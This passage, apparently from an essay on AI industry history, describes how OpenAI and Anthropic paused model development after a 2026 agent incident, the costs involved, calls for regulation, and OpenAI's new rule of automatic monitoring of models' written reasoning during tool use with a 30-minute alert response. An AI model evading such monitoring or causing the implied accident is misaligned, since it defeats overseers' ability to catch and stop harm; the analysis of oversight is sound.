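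A rough calculation shows why the companies limited training and left their products alone. Experts told Fortune that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the July attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. The lost research time would have cost more, but a company can absorb that loss without turning customers away. At its third-quarter rate of sales, Anthropic would take in about $7.7 billion over the six weeks of its delay. Much of that would come from agents, and the company would risk losing all of its agent revenue if it withdrew them and its competitors did not.

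Both chief executives now acknowledge that acting alone puts a company at a disadvantage. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in November that the September pause had hurt the company competitively, and asked for common standards so that companies that take longer over safety don't lose out. Amodei wrote that the only way to ensure widespread compliance is "to enshrine it in law". He wants federal law to require outside testing and to let a regulator block a model that is too dangerous. Both men have an interest in such rules, because a leading company can slow down more comfortably if nobody is allowed to overtake it. But their reasoning resembles what Tallinn told Karnofsky in 2011 about rivals under strategic pressure.

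### Whether anyone went back to tools

No company withdrew its agents from customers or promised to build only systems that give advice. Even OpenAI's ban on tool use ended once the company had repaired its defences. The lasting change was in supervision, and OpenAI now requires automatic monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or evaluation. For models like Astra, it requires this whenever they use tools at all. After the most serious alerts, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false or else stop the work. Under these rules, people investigate what a monitor reports, much as they do on Anthropic's internal platform, but they still don't approve each action.

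Branwen had allowed that laws and the fear of rare disasters might slow the adoption of agents for a time. Fear also caused the pauses of 2026, when a frightening accident and the prospect of a worse one led two leading companies to hold back without any law requiring it. But the pauses slowed the development of the next models, by anything from 11 days to a couple of months, while customers kept adopting agents as fast as OpenAI could supply the computing power. Branwen's forecast that the economic pressure would remain has held so far, though half a year is too short to show what a worse accident or a binding law would do.

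OpenAI shelved a model it was about to release, and Anthropic postponed its next one although no accident had forced it to. Economic pressure therefore does not prevent companies from holding back at all. But both companies kept selling agents, so the pauses are evidence only that a laboratory can delay its agents and watch them more closely. They did not test whether a laboratory could limit itself to tools and keep its customers.
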